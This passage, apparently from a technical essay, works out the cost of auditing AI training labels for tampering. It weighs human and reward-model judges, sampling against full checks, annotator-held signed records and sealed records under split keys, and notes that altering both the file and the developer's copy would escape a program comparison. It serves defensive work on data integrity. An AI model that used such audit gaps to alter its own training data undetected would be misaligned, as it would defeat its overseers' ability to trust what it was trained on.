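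Labels on expert work would take the most work to audit. *GDPval* reports that experts agreed with each other 71% of the time. With 29% disagreement, detecting that 1% of labels had been altered would take about 100,000 fresh judgements. Each judgement takes over an hour, so one person would need at least 50 years of full-time work.

AI judges could make the comparisons inexpensive. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, one of the reward models agreed with people 81% of the time. An audit using a judge with that rate of agreement would need about 34,000 comparisons, which would cost $340 at a cent each. That excludes the large set of trusted labels the auditor would first need, as with human judgements, to measure the normal rate of disagreement.

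### When checking everything is cheaper

If a program can read both the training file and the log, the developer should check every row, because sampling would save almost no money and leave a 5% risk.

When people have to do the checking, the choice depends on how much cheaper it is to work in bulk. Let b be the cost per label of a full check. Sampling is cheaper on average when

nc + qNb < Nb.

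With a margin of 10 labels, the sample contains about 26% of the dataset. Even if the audit can't escalate, sampling stops being cheaper once checking a sampled label costs about four times as much as checking one in bulk. With a margin of 1,000 labels, checking a sampled label could cost over 300 times as much before a full check became cheaper. Sampling also adds the cost of calculating the margin, which a full check doesn't need.

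Sampling can save less work when annotators keep the signed records on their own devices. Suppose 100 annotators made 1,000 choices each. A random sample of 298 labels would include choices from about 95 of them, so the auditor would have to contact nearly everyone. Once an annotator had connected a device, copying all 1,000 records would take little more effort than copying three. If the choices were spread evenly among 6,400 annotators, roughly the number who worked on NVIDIA's HelpSteer3-Preference, the same sample would involve only about 290 people, and the auditor would avoid contacting more than 6,000 others.

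Sampling also makes sense when each record is sealed, for example because two organisations each hold half of a decryption key and must both approve every request. If the records are private conversations, opening 298 is a much smaller intrusion than opening 100,000, even if the cost is the same.

A developer could combine the two approaches. A program would compare every row of the training file with the developer's own copy of the log, and an outside auditor would open a random sample of the sealed originals to test that copy. If the program found no differences and 298 originals matched the copy, the auditor could rule out 1,000 or more altered labels at a 5% risk limit for about $3,000. But with a margin of 50, the auditor would still have to open about 5,800 originals, at a cost of $58,000, because the program can't detect a change made to both the file and the copy.
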